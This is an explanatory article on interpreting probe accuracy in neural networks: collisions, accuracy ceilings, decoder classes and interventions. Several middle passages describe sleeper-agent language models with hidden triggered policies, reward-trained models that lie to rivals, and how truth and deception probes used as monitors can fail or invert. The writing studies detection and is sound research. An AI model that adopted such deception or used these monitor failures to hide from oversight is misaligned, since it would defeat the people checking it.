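# Probe accuracy and what a neural network's representation contains: how to test for absent, hidden and unused information

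## What a probe score can and cannot tell you

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the number of objects in a picture, or whether a statement is true. The probe's score alone doesn't establish whether the network represents the property, though researchers often conclude that it does when the score is high and that it doesn't when the score is low. A probe can score well on information the network never uses and badly on information the network needs for every answer.

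### How researchers train and score a probe

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. These numbers are called activations. An input's representation at a given place in the network is the vector of activations there. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer, so "the representation of this sentence" is ambiguous unless you specify a layer and a token position. Some studies narrow the representation further to a subspace, which includes only certain directions within the vector.

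To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs, labels each one with the target property, runs the network on all of them and saves the activations at the chosen place. The probe then learns to predict the labels from the saved vectors. The network stays frozen throughout (its own weights do not change), so any information the probe draws from a vector was already there. Most probes are linear, and the standard one is logistic regression:

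$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the representation and $p$ is the predicted probability that the property holds. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the log loss, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage and deception by language models, trains its linear probes this way, one at each of six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

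Researchers score a probe on labelled inputs that were not used to train it, because a flexible probe could memorise its training labels and score 100% even on noise. A held-out score still needs a baseline for comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method in language research, Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the score from always guessing the most common label, or from probing a network with random weights. Probes of random networks often score higher than people expect.

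### Where probes came from

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same idea to image-recognition networks by attaching linear classifiers to their layers. They called the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places at once without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe predicting the image's class misclassified 99% of validation images at the input and 31% after the last block of layers.

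In Alain and Bengio's paper, linear probes were more accurate the deeper they sat in the network. But a layer computed from the one before it cannot add information about the input, a principle called the data processing inequality. The probes' error therefore measured how easily a linear classifier could use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer held. They compare a photograph of a lion with a raw hexadecimal dump of the same lion. The dump contains more information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

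Much of the later work interpreted probe scores more loosely. Belinkov quotes authors who took a high score as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words. They took a low score to mean that the information was missing or unusable. Some also thought that a linear probe, because it is simple, would find the features the network itself uses.

### Four claims, one number

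The weakest claim a score can support is that the property is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers it from the representation. A high score on enough held-out inputs nearly proves this, because the probe is such a function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that a very flexible probe can seem to build a property out of noise. They suspect that this illusion comes from small test sets, which is easy to fix by using a larger one.

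A successful probe shows only that information is available in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe on wav2vec2, a speech model, that identifies the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores don't show which kind of information shapes the activations more. A high score also doesn't show that the probe found the property itself rather than something correlated with it. For example, a probe for grammatical category may simply be identifying the word.

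Levinstein and Herrmann raised the same worry about probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. These probes did badly on negated statements, which suggested that they had learned something that correlated with truth in the training set but not reliably outside it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, replies that a successful probe still shows that the activations carry correlational information about the property. That is correct, but a score alone can show little beyond that correlation.

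A stronger claim is that the property is accessible to a stated decoder class, meaning the set of functions the probe can learn, such as all linear maps or all two-layer networks of a given width. A probe's score is direct evidence for this claim as long as the claim names the class, because showing that a property is accessible to a linear map is very different from showing that it is accessible to a large network.

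A network uses a property when its output causally depends on that property, and a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of use. Belinkov mentions work by Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easy to extract. But he also describes Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed properties that probes had read with high accuracy and found that the model's performance did not necessarily fall much. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. Intervening on the activations had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe scores could not have identified because they were the same at every layer.

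The fourth, practical claim is that the probe predicts the property well enough to raise an alarm. This can be true even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a hidden harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a simple detector for them. They recorded the model's activations on short exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for one answer from the average for the other. The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is guessing.) The alarm does not depend on whether the model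 relies on that direction. The detector does have to keep working on inputs unlike those it was built from, and a causal test would not show whether it does.

### Three bits

A small network shows most of these failures exactly. Its inputs are three independent fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each coded as +1 or −1. It outputs $a$ XOR $b$ (exclusive or), which is "yes" if $a$ and $b$ differ and "no" if they match. The product $ab$ gives the answer, since it is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match. The output does not depend on $c$.

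Suppose one layer holds representation A = $(a, b, c)$, the three input bits unchanged. A logistic probe for $c$ puts its weight on the third coordinate and classifies every input correctly. But flipping $c$ never changes the output, so the network does not use the bit, even though it is present and a linear probe can easily decode it.

Now train the same kind of probe on A to predict the network's own answer. Knowing $a$ alone leaves that answer at fifty-fifty. The same goes for $b$ and for $c$, so no coordinate earns any weight. The log loss has a single minimum here, at zero weight on everything: the probe assigns probability 0.5 to every input, at a loss of exactly one bit, which is what a coin toss would cost. (With a finite training set the fitted weights land slightly off zero and the accuracy can then come out anywhere between 25% and 75%. The loss stays close to one bit, which is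 a good reason to report it.)

Other linear probes can do somewhat better than logistic regression. The rule "predict that they differ unless both are +1" is a linear threshold, and it is wrong only when both are −1, so it scores 75%. No linear threshold can score higher, because no straight line separates the two matching corners of a square from the two differing ones. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises log loss rather than the number of errors. But a linear probe that is given the product $ab$ as an extra input scores 100%.

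Representation B = $(a, c)$ is at another point in the same network. It lacks $b$, which must reach the output by another route for the network to compute its answer. For every value of $(a, c)$, the answer is "yes" for half of the inputs and "no" for the other half, so no decoder can exceed 50% accuracy.

| Representation | Target | Logistic regression | Best linear threshold | Best decoder of any kind | Does the output depend on the target? |
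|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = $(a, b, c)$ | $c$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| A = $(a, b, c)$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 50% | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| B = $(a, c)$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes, but not through B alone |

For both A and B, the logistic probe assigns probability 0.5 to $a$ XOR $b$ and has one bit of loss, although the answer is hidden from the probe in A and absent from B. Training the same probe on more data would not distinguish these cases. The network relies on A for the property that the probe missed, since its output changes when either $a$ or $b$ flips alone and stays the same when both flip.

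The example also shows two different errors that people often confuse. The first is to conclude, when the probe with access to $ab$ scores 100% on A, that the network has already computed the answer at this layer. The probe is doing the multiplication, and the network does its own later. The second is to conclude that the network uses $c$ because a probe can recover it, when the probe merely copies $c$ from the representation. Restricting probes to linear maps guards against the first error but not the second.

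That restriction can also make a probe miss information. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that an arbitrarily flexible probe may succeed through its own power, but notes that probes for syntax already need a quadratic geometry, which a linear readout would miss. A linear probe can also do poorly because of the choice of target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy on whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62–75% on whether it was black or white. The structure is the same as in the example of the three bits, because a stone's colour is the exclusive or of whose stone it is and which colour is to move.

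*Representation in large language models* holds that if all attempted probes fail, this is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on which probes were tried, since a hundred logistic probes on A would all fail. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) interprets his own null result more cautiously. He searched a language model's activations for the continuation of a path the model had not chosen. His decoder reached 0.521, where chance was 0.5 (p = 0.18), although the method had passed its specified positive controls (cases in which it ought to succeed). He concluded that the failure is a finding about the instrument and the cases he tested, and does not establish that the information is absent.

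### Probes for truth and deception

These distinctions matter in practice for probes of truthfulness and deception, because people propose to act on their scores. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes growing interest in using linear probes as automated monitors, which would flag deceptive outputs without human labelling. Such a monitor can detect deception even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. But if a truth probe fails on a deceptive model, that does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

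*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it was trained to find. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe fitted on ally trials then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means its rankings were almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

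This happens because the true bit and the prescribed answer (the one the model should give) are the same on ally trials, so the training data does not determine which one the probe has learned. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer must rank the truth in reverse. The true bit is again an exclusive or, this time of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, so no linear readout of those two alone can match the truth labels on ally and rival trials together. Jayabahu fitted the mixed probes on these combined labels. Their score of 1.000 does not by itself show that they match the labels on both kinds of trial, because it covers only rival trials, where the ally probe with its sign reversed would also rank the truth almost perfectly.

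*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses the general form of this problem, which it credits to Marks (2024). Real models often represent the exclusive or of two features along a direction that a linear probe can read, so they won't necessarily resemble layer A, where a linear probe can't read it. A probe trained for one feature on data where the other never varies may learn the exclusive or instead, and it will give the wrong answer once the other feature changes. In the paper's toy network, reading the exclusive or takes much larger weights, so the usual penalty on large weights should favour the plain feature, but Jayabahu's probes inverted despite having such a penalty.

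Jayabahu's result has limits, most of which he states himself. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and they needed labelled lies, which nobody has for a model whose deception is still undetected. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be decoding a retained copy of the prompt. The result also supports only the claim that the information is present and accessible, not that the model uses it. When he added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful at the strengths he tried. In a version of Gemma that was only instructed to deceive, the ally-only probe changed behaviour over a far wider range than the mixed probe, although it was much worse at identifying the truth.

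What a truth probe detects therefore depends heavily on its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examines eight published linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in the make-up of their training sets. Some are called deception probes although they are effectively trained to detect lies. Kumar likewise attributes the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data. After training on text in more varied styles, his probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. This result is encouraging for detection, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probes read.

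In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B uses the information that a truth probe reads from its activations. They split the activations into thousands of learned features and ranked these in two ways, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only by probe weight and 1% for 16 random ones. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested removal on the other, the gap narrowed, with the shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore do affect the answer, but they are a poor guide to what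 drives it.

### The order of the tests

The tests that separate these cases run from least to most work, and the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. A study should first look for collisions, which are pairs of inputs that have different labels but the same representation, like the two inputs in B that differ only in $b$. If collisions are common, no decoder can do well, so there is no point in searching for a better one. The study should next compare any high score with baselines, including control tasks, whose labels are random so that a probe can learn them only by memorising. If the score is low and collisions are rare, the probe may be at fault. The researcher should then try several classes of decoder and compare their usable information, which is the number of bits by which access to the representation improves each class's predictions.

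Interventions come last because they need a candidate to intervene on. Erasure removes the property and checks whether the output changes. Replacing the property with its value from another input is a sharper test because the researcher can predict the new output. In the three-bit network, replacing $b$ in A with its value from another input should flip the output exactly when the two values differ, while replacing $c$ should change nothing. Any intervention can mislead, however, by forcing the network into states that no real input produces.

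## Check whether inputs with different answers share one representation

If two inputs with different answers have the same representation (a collision), any probe or other decoder, however large, will give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. In practice, the two representations need only match within a stated tolerance.

Two inputs collide when they share a representation but have different answers. Zhang, Nord and Chen (2022), in *Learning Representation for Bayesian Optimization with Collision-free Regularization*, distinguish collisions from "feature collapse", where distinct inputs map to the same point whatever their labels. Collapse does no harm if the labels agree. For example, a representation that maps every noun to one point is ideal for detecting nouns. Zhang and colleagues also trained two networks that had similar training errors although one had many more collisions,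 so a low training error is not evidence that collisions are absent.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let $p(h, z)$ be the probability that a random input has representation $h$ and answer $z$. A decoder $d$ picks one answer for each $h$, so its accuracy is the sum of $p(h, d(h))$ over all representations. Its choice at one $h$ doesn't affect its score at any other, so the best decoder simply picks the most probable answer at each:

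$$\text{ceiling} = \sum_h \max_z \, p(h, z)$$

In layer B of the three-bit network, each of the four representations occurs with probability 1/8 for each of the two answers, so a probe's accuracy can be at most 4 × 1/8 = 50%.

Now take 1,000 matched pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in the target property and in as little else as possible. Each of the 2,000 inputs has probability 1/2,000. A pair with two separate representations adds 2/2,000 to the ceiling, and a pair that collides adds 1/2,000. If $k$ pairs collide, the ceiling is

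$$\frac{2(1000-k) + k}{2000} = 1 - \frac{k}{2000}$$

With 200 collisions, no decoder can exceed 90% accuracy. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound in the form $1 - \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs that collide. Collisions between members of different pairs can lower the bound further.

This ceiling applies to the 1,000 pairs, which were chosen because they were hard. If pairs like these make up 1% of ordinary inputs, the ceiling on ordinary inputs drops by only half a percentage point even if every pair collides.

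When inputs have no certain answer, the condition depends on how you score the decoder. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, shows that a representation permits the best possible score exactly when the inputs that share it also share an optimal answer. In his example, two inputs have probabilities of "yes" of 0.55 and 0.95. Merging them doesn't lower accuracy, since "yes" is the best guess for both. But under log loss the decoder should report the probabilities, and if the two inputs are equally common, merging them raises the average loss by about 0.17 bits. A study that measures log loss can therefore find a shortfall that accuracy would miss.

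You can't compute the ceiling by applying the formula directly to a sample of activations. Activations are long lists of decimals, so in most samples every vector is unique and the formula returns 100%, even if the vectors are pure noise. A useful check has to search deliberately for inputs that have different answers but the same vector, and usually has to count those with nearly identical vectors too.

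### Three ways to search

The search has to examine the activations, because outputs don't show whether two inputs share a representation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that you can add a coordinate to a representation and extend the later layers to ignore it. Every output stays the same, but two inputs that used to share a representation may now have different ones.

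The check can start with matched pairs of inputs that have different answers. For example, to test whether a state holds a count, you might measure the distance between the representations of a string of fifty ones and a string of fifty-one. You can then compare that distance with the distance between the representations of inputs that have the same answer but differ in some irrelevant way.

Sometimes you can work out a collision from the network's arithmetic. Cakiroglu and colleagues did this for models that take both images and text, which typically shrink an image before processing it. The resizing software uses whole-number weights, so certain patterns of pixel changes cancel exactly. When bicubic resizing, a common method, halves an image, you can add multiples of 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring columns of pixels without changing the shrunken image. They used such patterns to make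 pairs of images with different numbers of marks, so a counting question has a different correct answer for each image. All 45 pairs they built for three models were bit-for-bit identical after preprocessing, while none of the 147 control attempts produced an identical pair. In each of the 18 pairs they scored, the model's decision score was exactly the same for both images.

Their controls show how easily nearly identical outputs can be mistaken for an exact collision. When the researchers computed 72 patterns with ordinary decimals and rounded them, about 1% of the output values still differed, and a decoder could in principle use those values. The study proves that exact collisions exist in deployed software, but not that they cause many everyday errors. The construction needs image sizes that natural images rarely have, and the researchers did not measure how many everyday errors come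 from lost detail.

Matched pairs only test the differences you thought of, so the next step is to take a large sample of ordinary inputs and find each one's nearest neighbour with a different label. Some of the closest pairs will be labelling mistakes, so you need to read them yourself. Cakiroglu and colleagues describe a benchmark by Tong and colleagues (2024) that uses a similar search to collect images that look different to people but have similar embeddings in CLIP, an image encoder.

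The third method uses gradient descent to create a collision. You start with two inputs that have different answers and repeatedly adjust one to bring its representation closer to the other's, without changing its answer. You then need to check that the answer is still the same, because the optimisation can turn a picture into noise that has no answer. Vision researchers call an input that reproduces another input's activations a model metamer. They call a network excessively invariant if it fails to respond to changes that alter the correct answer. If the method succeeds, it proves that the network can confuse two inputs with different answers, but an input unlike any in ordinary use barely affects the ceiling on probe accuracy for ordinary inputs. Failing to find a collision proves very little, since gradient descent can get stuck.

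### How close counts as the same

If a representation has no noise, only exact equality rules out every decoder. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that when two such representations differ at all, some decoder can tell them apart perfectly. If there is noise, each input has a distribution of possible representations, and the best accuracy on a pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

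Setting a tolerance requires measuring the noise, which can be done by running the same input many times, with the hardware, batch sizes and number format that the real system uses, and recording how its representation moves. The tolerance should depend on how far noise moves the representations along the line between the two being compared. In high dimensions, two representations can be closer than the total distance noise moves them and still not be a collision. If noise moves a vector of 4,096 numbers by a total distance of 1, spread evenly over all directions, it typically moves the vector by only 1/64 along any single direction. Two inputs whose representations are 0.5 apart are then easy to distinguish, even though the noise moves each representation twice that far.

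The number format also limits how small a useful tolerance can be. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. For coordinates of that size, a tolerance of one millionth is equivalent to requiring exact equality.

Another way to set the tolerance is to ask what difference the later layers can respond to. If those layers can magnify a difference by at most a factor $L$ (their Lipschitz constant), two representations at distance $\delta$ lead to outputs at most $L\delta$ apart. *TIDE* (2026) applies this to tokens whose states are nearly identical. If the correct outputs for two such tokens differ by more than $L\delta$, the next block can't get both right, however many parameters it has. More training might increase $L$, though, so this limit applies only to the network as currently trained. Calculated values of $L$ also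 tend to be much larger than any magnification observed in the network. It is usually better to move one representation towards the other in small steps and record when the output changes.

These tolerances support different conclusions. Noise limits every decoder, but the later layers' insensitivity limits only this network, so a probe may still read a difference that the network can't use. It helps to say which tolerance you're using and to report results at several values. For a numerical property such as a count, Zhang and colleagues penalize a pair of inputs if the distance between their representations is less than $\lambda$ times the difference between their labels, where $\lambda$ is a constant the researcher sets.

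### A bound from nearest neighbours

For near-collisions there is a classic result by Cover and Hart (1967) that avoids choosing a tolerance. Classify each input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour in the representation, and call the error rate $R_{NN}$. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error any decoder could achieve. For two classes and a very large sample,

$$R^* \le R_{NN} \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

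In a very large sample, an input and its nearest neighbour are so close that both have essentially the same probability of each label. Call the probability of the rarer label at that point $r$. The best decoder errs there with probability $r$. Copying the neighbour errs whenever the two labels disagree, which has probability $2r(1-r)$. Averaging over all points gives the bound, because the average of $2r(1-r)$ can't exceed its value at the average $r$. Solving for the best possible error gives

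$$R^* \ge \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R_{NN}}}{2}$$

If the nearest-neighbour error is 0.18, the best possible error is at least (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.18))/2 = 0.10, so no decoder can exceed 90% accuracy.

Real samples, however, are rarely large enough. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the nearest neighbour may be far away and have quite different label probabilities. If one coordinate gives the answer perfectly and 4,000 others are noise of the same size, the noise determines which neighbour is nearest. The nearest-neighbour error is then close to 50%, and the formula suggests that almost nothing is recoverable, even though a linear probe could score nearly 100%. So a bound of 0.10 from activations is an estimate, and any probe with a held-out error clearly below 0.10 refutes it. Repeating the calculation on increasingly large samples also helps, because an error rate that is still falling has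 not reached its large-sample value.

This bound doesn't apply to matched pairs because it assumes independent draws. In a matched set, an input's nearest neighbour is often its own partner, which has the opposite label by design. The nearest-neighbour error can then approach 100% even when a simple rule separates every pair, and above 50% the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

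### Why the information is usually there

For many representations the search will find nothing, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this. Processing an input can't add information about it, as the data processing inequality states, but it doesn't have to lose any either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a challenge to probing as a whole. They define what a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$ as their mutual information:

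$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the representation. No one can measure the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average log loss is always at least as large, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, rather than the simple ones usually preferred.

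I think their conclusion is hard to avoid if the question is whether information is present, but it also makes that question less interesting. They assume that BERT, an early transformer language model, gives a different vector to every word in every possible sentence. One could then in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. They acknowledge that this assumption ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

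Their experiments also show how far a real probe can be from the theoretical quantity. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Their best probe of BERT left 0.23 bits, and their best probe of fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, left 0.39. In Basque the order reversed, with 0.36 bits left for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. Under their assumption, BERT's vectors determine the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText's, and the reversal must come from imperfect probes and limited data.

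Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers study ease of extraction instead. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) does this with a measure that accounts for finite data and imperfect probes. Under this measure, processing can increase information, which fits the common intuition that a network makes some properties easier to extract. Usable information, which is defined for a class of decoders fixed in advance, is also meant to measure ease of extraction.

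*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token in current language models, which is close to the uniqueness assumption. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum input length, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Every component must be real-analytic (a kind of smooth function), as common activation functions such as GELU are. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

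The researchers treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They find one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different states, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. The researchers then show that a gradient step can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume, so training doesn't cause the two prompts to share a state.

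They also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of web and other text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all. The models included the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and a small model trained on children's stories. No two states were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, the threshold for a collision, and even the closest pairs were usually much farther apart than that. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions.

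Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This seems right for ordinary prompts and a complete last-token state at normal precision, provided that the prompt determines the property. A failed probe of that state is evidence of how accessible the information is, but almost no evidence of whether it is present.

But the theorem is about real numbers, and computers store rounded ones. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt can carry almost 17 bits. This means there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of those prompts must share a state, and the guarantee can't hold exactly for the stored numbers. This doesn't show that any two sensible documents share a state, because most of those prompts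 are gibberish.

Even when a representation contains information, that information may also be hard to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, and it reconstructed all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error. But the algorithm needs the states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work, although by the theorem that state determines the whole prompt.

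### Where collisions are likely

The guarantee covers a complete state at the last token, and many studies probe something smaller. Some probe an earlier token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the state at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens, so two prompts that differ only after that have exactly the same state there. Other studies project activations onto a few directions. This discards every difference outside those directions, so inputs whose activations were far apart can end up at the same point. Averaging can also discard word order. If each word has one fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, so no decoder can tell from it who was bitten.

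Storing activations in fewer bits can also create collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions among last-token states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the weights of several models to 4 bits, since low-precision weights don't force the activations to be low-precision.

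The check matters most when someone has trained a representation to discard information. Many reinforcement learning systems compress an agent's observations into a short vector, which the agent uses to choose its actions. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examine three common ways to train the compressor. They say that a representation aliases two states if it represents them identically, and that it can support the best policy only if aliased states have the same best action. This is the collision condition with the best action as the target property.

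Two of the three training objectives can fail this test. One trains the current vector to predict the next without using the agent's action. In a four-state example, two states lead to the same next states equally often when the agent acts at random, so this objective allows the representation to merge them. But the agent needs opposite actions in the two states to reach the reward, and with the merged representation it earned 0.5 instead of 1.0. Another objective trains the vectors to predict which action the agent took between two states, so the representation can omit anything the agent can't control. Rakelly and colleagues point out that a self-driving car trained this way could fail to represent the colour of the traffic light. They prove that the third objective, which trains the current vector and the action together to predict the next vector, suffices for any reward.

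They also tested the objectives on images from a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent doesn't control the fruit, and a decoder located it poorly from the representation learned with the action-revealing objective. Agents using that representation learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a version where the paddle also had to open a gripper, a decoder could predict the gripper's state only at about chance from the representation learned with the objective that ignores actions. Agents using that representation also did badly. A decoder and an agent could both fail on information that is present but hard to read, so the four-state example is stronger evidence of aliasing. The game shows that the problem also arises with trained networks and images.

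A representation may distinguish all states that have different best actions and still not be enough to learn those actions. Rakelly and colleagues explain that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if states that share a representation also agree on the value of every action. Action values are therefore a better target property than best actions for judging whether a representation suits further training.

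### Long inputs at low precision

Language models can give nearly identical representations to different inputs when the inputs are long and repetitive. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that the last token's final representations in the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, assuming that the model's information about position fades with distance. This happens because attention computes weighted averages, so one extra token has less effect in a longer sequence.

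The researchers measured this convergence in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string of ones. At a length of around 50, adding another one changed the last state by an amount near the limit of the machine's precision. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied. When the task was to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart, which is a simple remedy. The same paper reports that Gemini 1.5, a larger model, failed at similar tasks. Given a string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to report the last digit as one at a length of about 300. These errors fit the convergence explanation, but the researchers measured activations in Gemma and errors in Gemini, so they didn't show that convergence caused the errors.

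This doesn't contradict the search by Nikolaou and colleagues. They rule out exact equality, whereas Barbero and colleagues find differences that shrink until the number format can barely represent them. Two prompts from Wikipedia or a code archive also almost never differ by only a single repeated token, so a random sample of 100,000 would be unlikely to contain such pairs. Even the test that appended every vocabulary token changed the last token, which feeds directly into the state being compared, but the pairs in Barbero and colleagues' theorem end in the same token.

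*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only sequences with a repeated last token. The theorem also requires positional information to fade with length and to be absent from the values that attention averages. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for a one-layer transformer, in which the last state of a long run of one token converges to the state of that token alone. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a limit in which the last state depends only on the current token. Useful language models don't behave like that at ordinary lengths, so I would treat this limit as a description of the extreme case.

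The type of attention also matters. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) repeats the one-token test with standard attention and with a sparse version that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The gap fell rapidly towards zero with standard attention, but remained clear up to 128,000 tokens with the sparse version. Checking for rank collapse, where all the token states in a deep network become alike, is not a substitute for this test. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proves that rank collapse implies the convergence that Barbero and colleagues describe, but rank collapse is the stronger condition, so a network without it can still have near-collisions.

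### Other routes to the answer

A collision limits every decoder that reads only the colliding representation. It limits the network only if all the network's information about the property has to pass through that representation. In a transformer this is often false, because later layers can attend to other tokens. Suppose two prompts differ in their third word and have the same state at the tenth token in layer 5. Layer 6 can still read the difference from the third token's state, and the model may answer both prompts correctly. Cakiroglu and colleagues explicitly require that nothing after the point of collision can read the original image, or any earlier stage of processing, by another path. *TIDE* describes a model deliberately designed to break this requirement, with an added memory that supplies each token's identity again at every layer.

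The model computes its next-token prediction from the last token's state after the final layer alone, so two inputs that share this state get the same prediction. At an earlier layer, a collision limits the network only if the two inputs have the same states at every position that later layers can read. If they collide at a single position, you can conclude only that this vector lacks the information to tell them apart and that no probe of it will do better than the ceiling.

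## Check whether the probe learned the answer by itself

When a representation identifies its input, a flexible probe can work out the answer by itself. For example, if the vector at each position makes it easy to tell which word is there, a part-of-speech probe can learn that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" is an adverb. It then needs only the word from the network and supplies the part of speech itself. Testing on new sentences doesn't expose this, because they mostly contain words the probe saw in training.

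The share of test items a probe can get right by lookup depends on the dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked how many test items in 17 common probing datasets a probe could get right by memorizing the same item from training. They report 97% for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text, but 3% for a dataset about relations between nouns. The 97% is probably too high, since many common words take different tags in different sentences. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, a probe could still score high with no grammar in the representation.

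A probe can also compute the label from other information, as the probe with access to the product $ab$ did in the three-bit network. The control task, the best-known check, can detect a probe that memorises labels but not one that computes them.

### Give every word a random label

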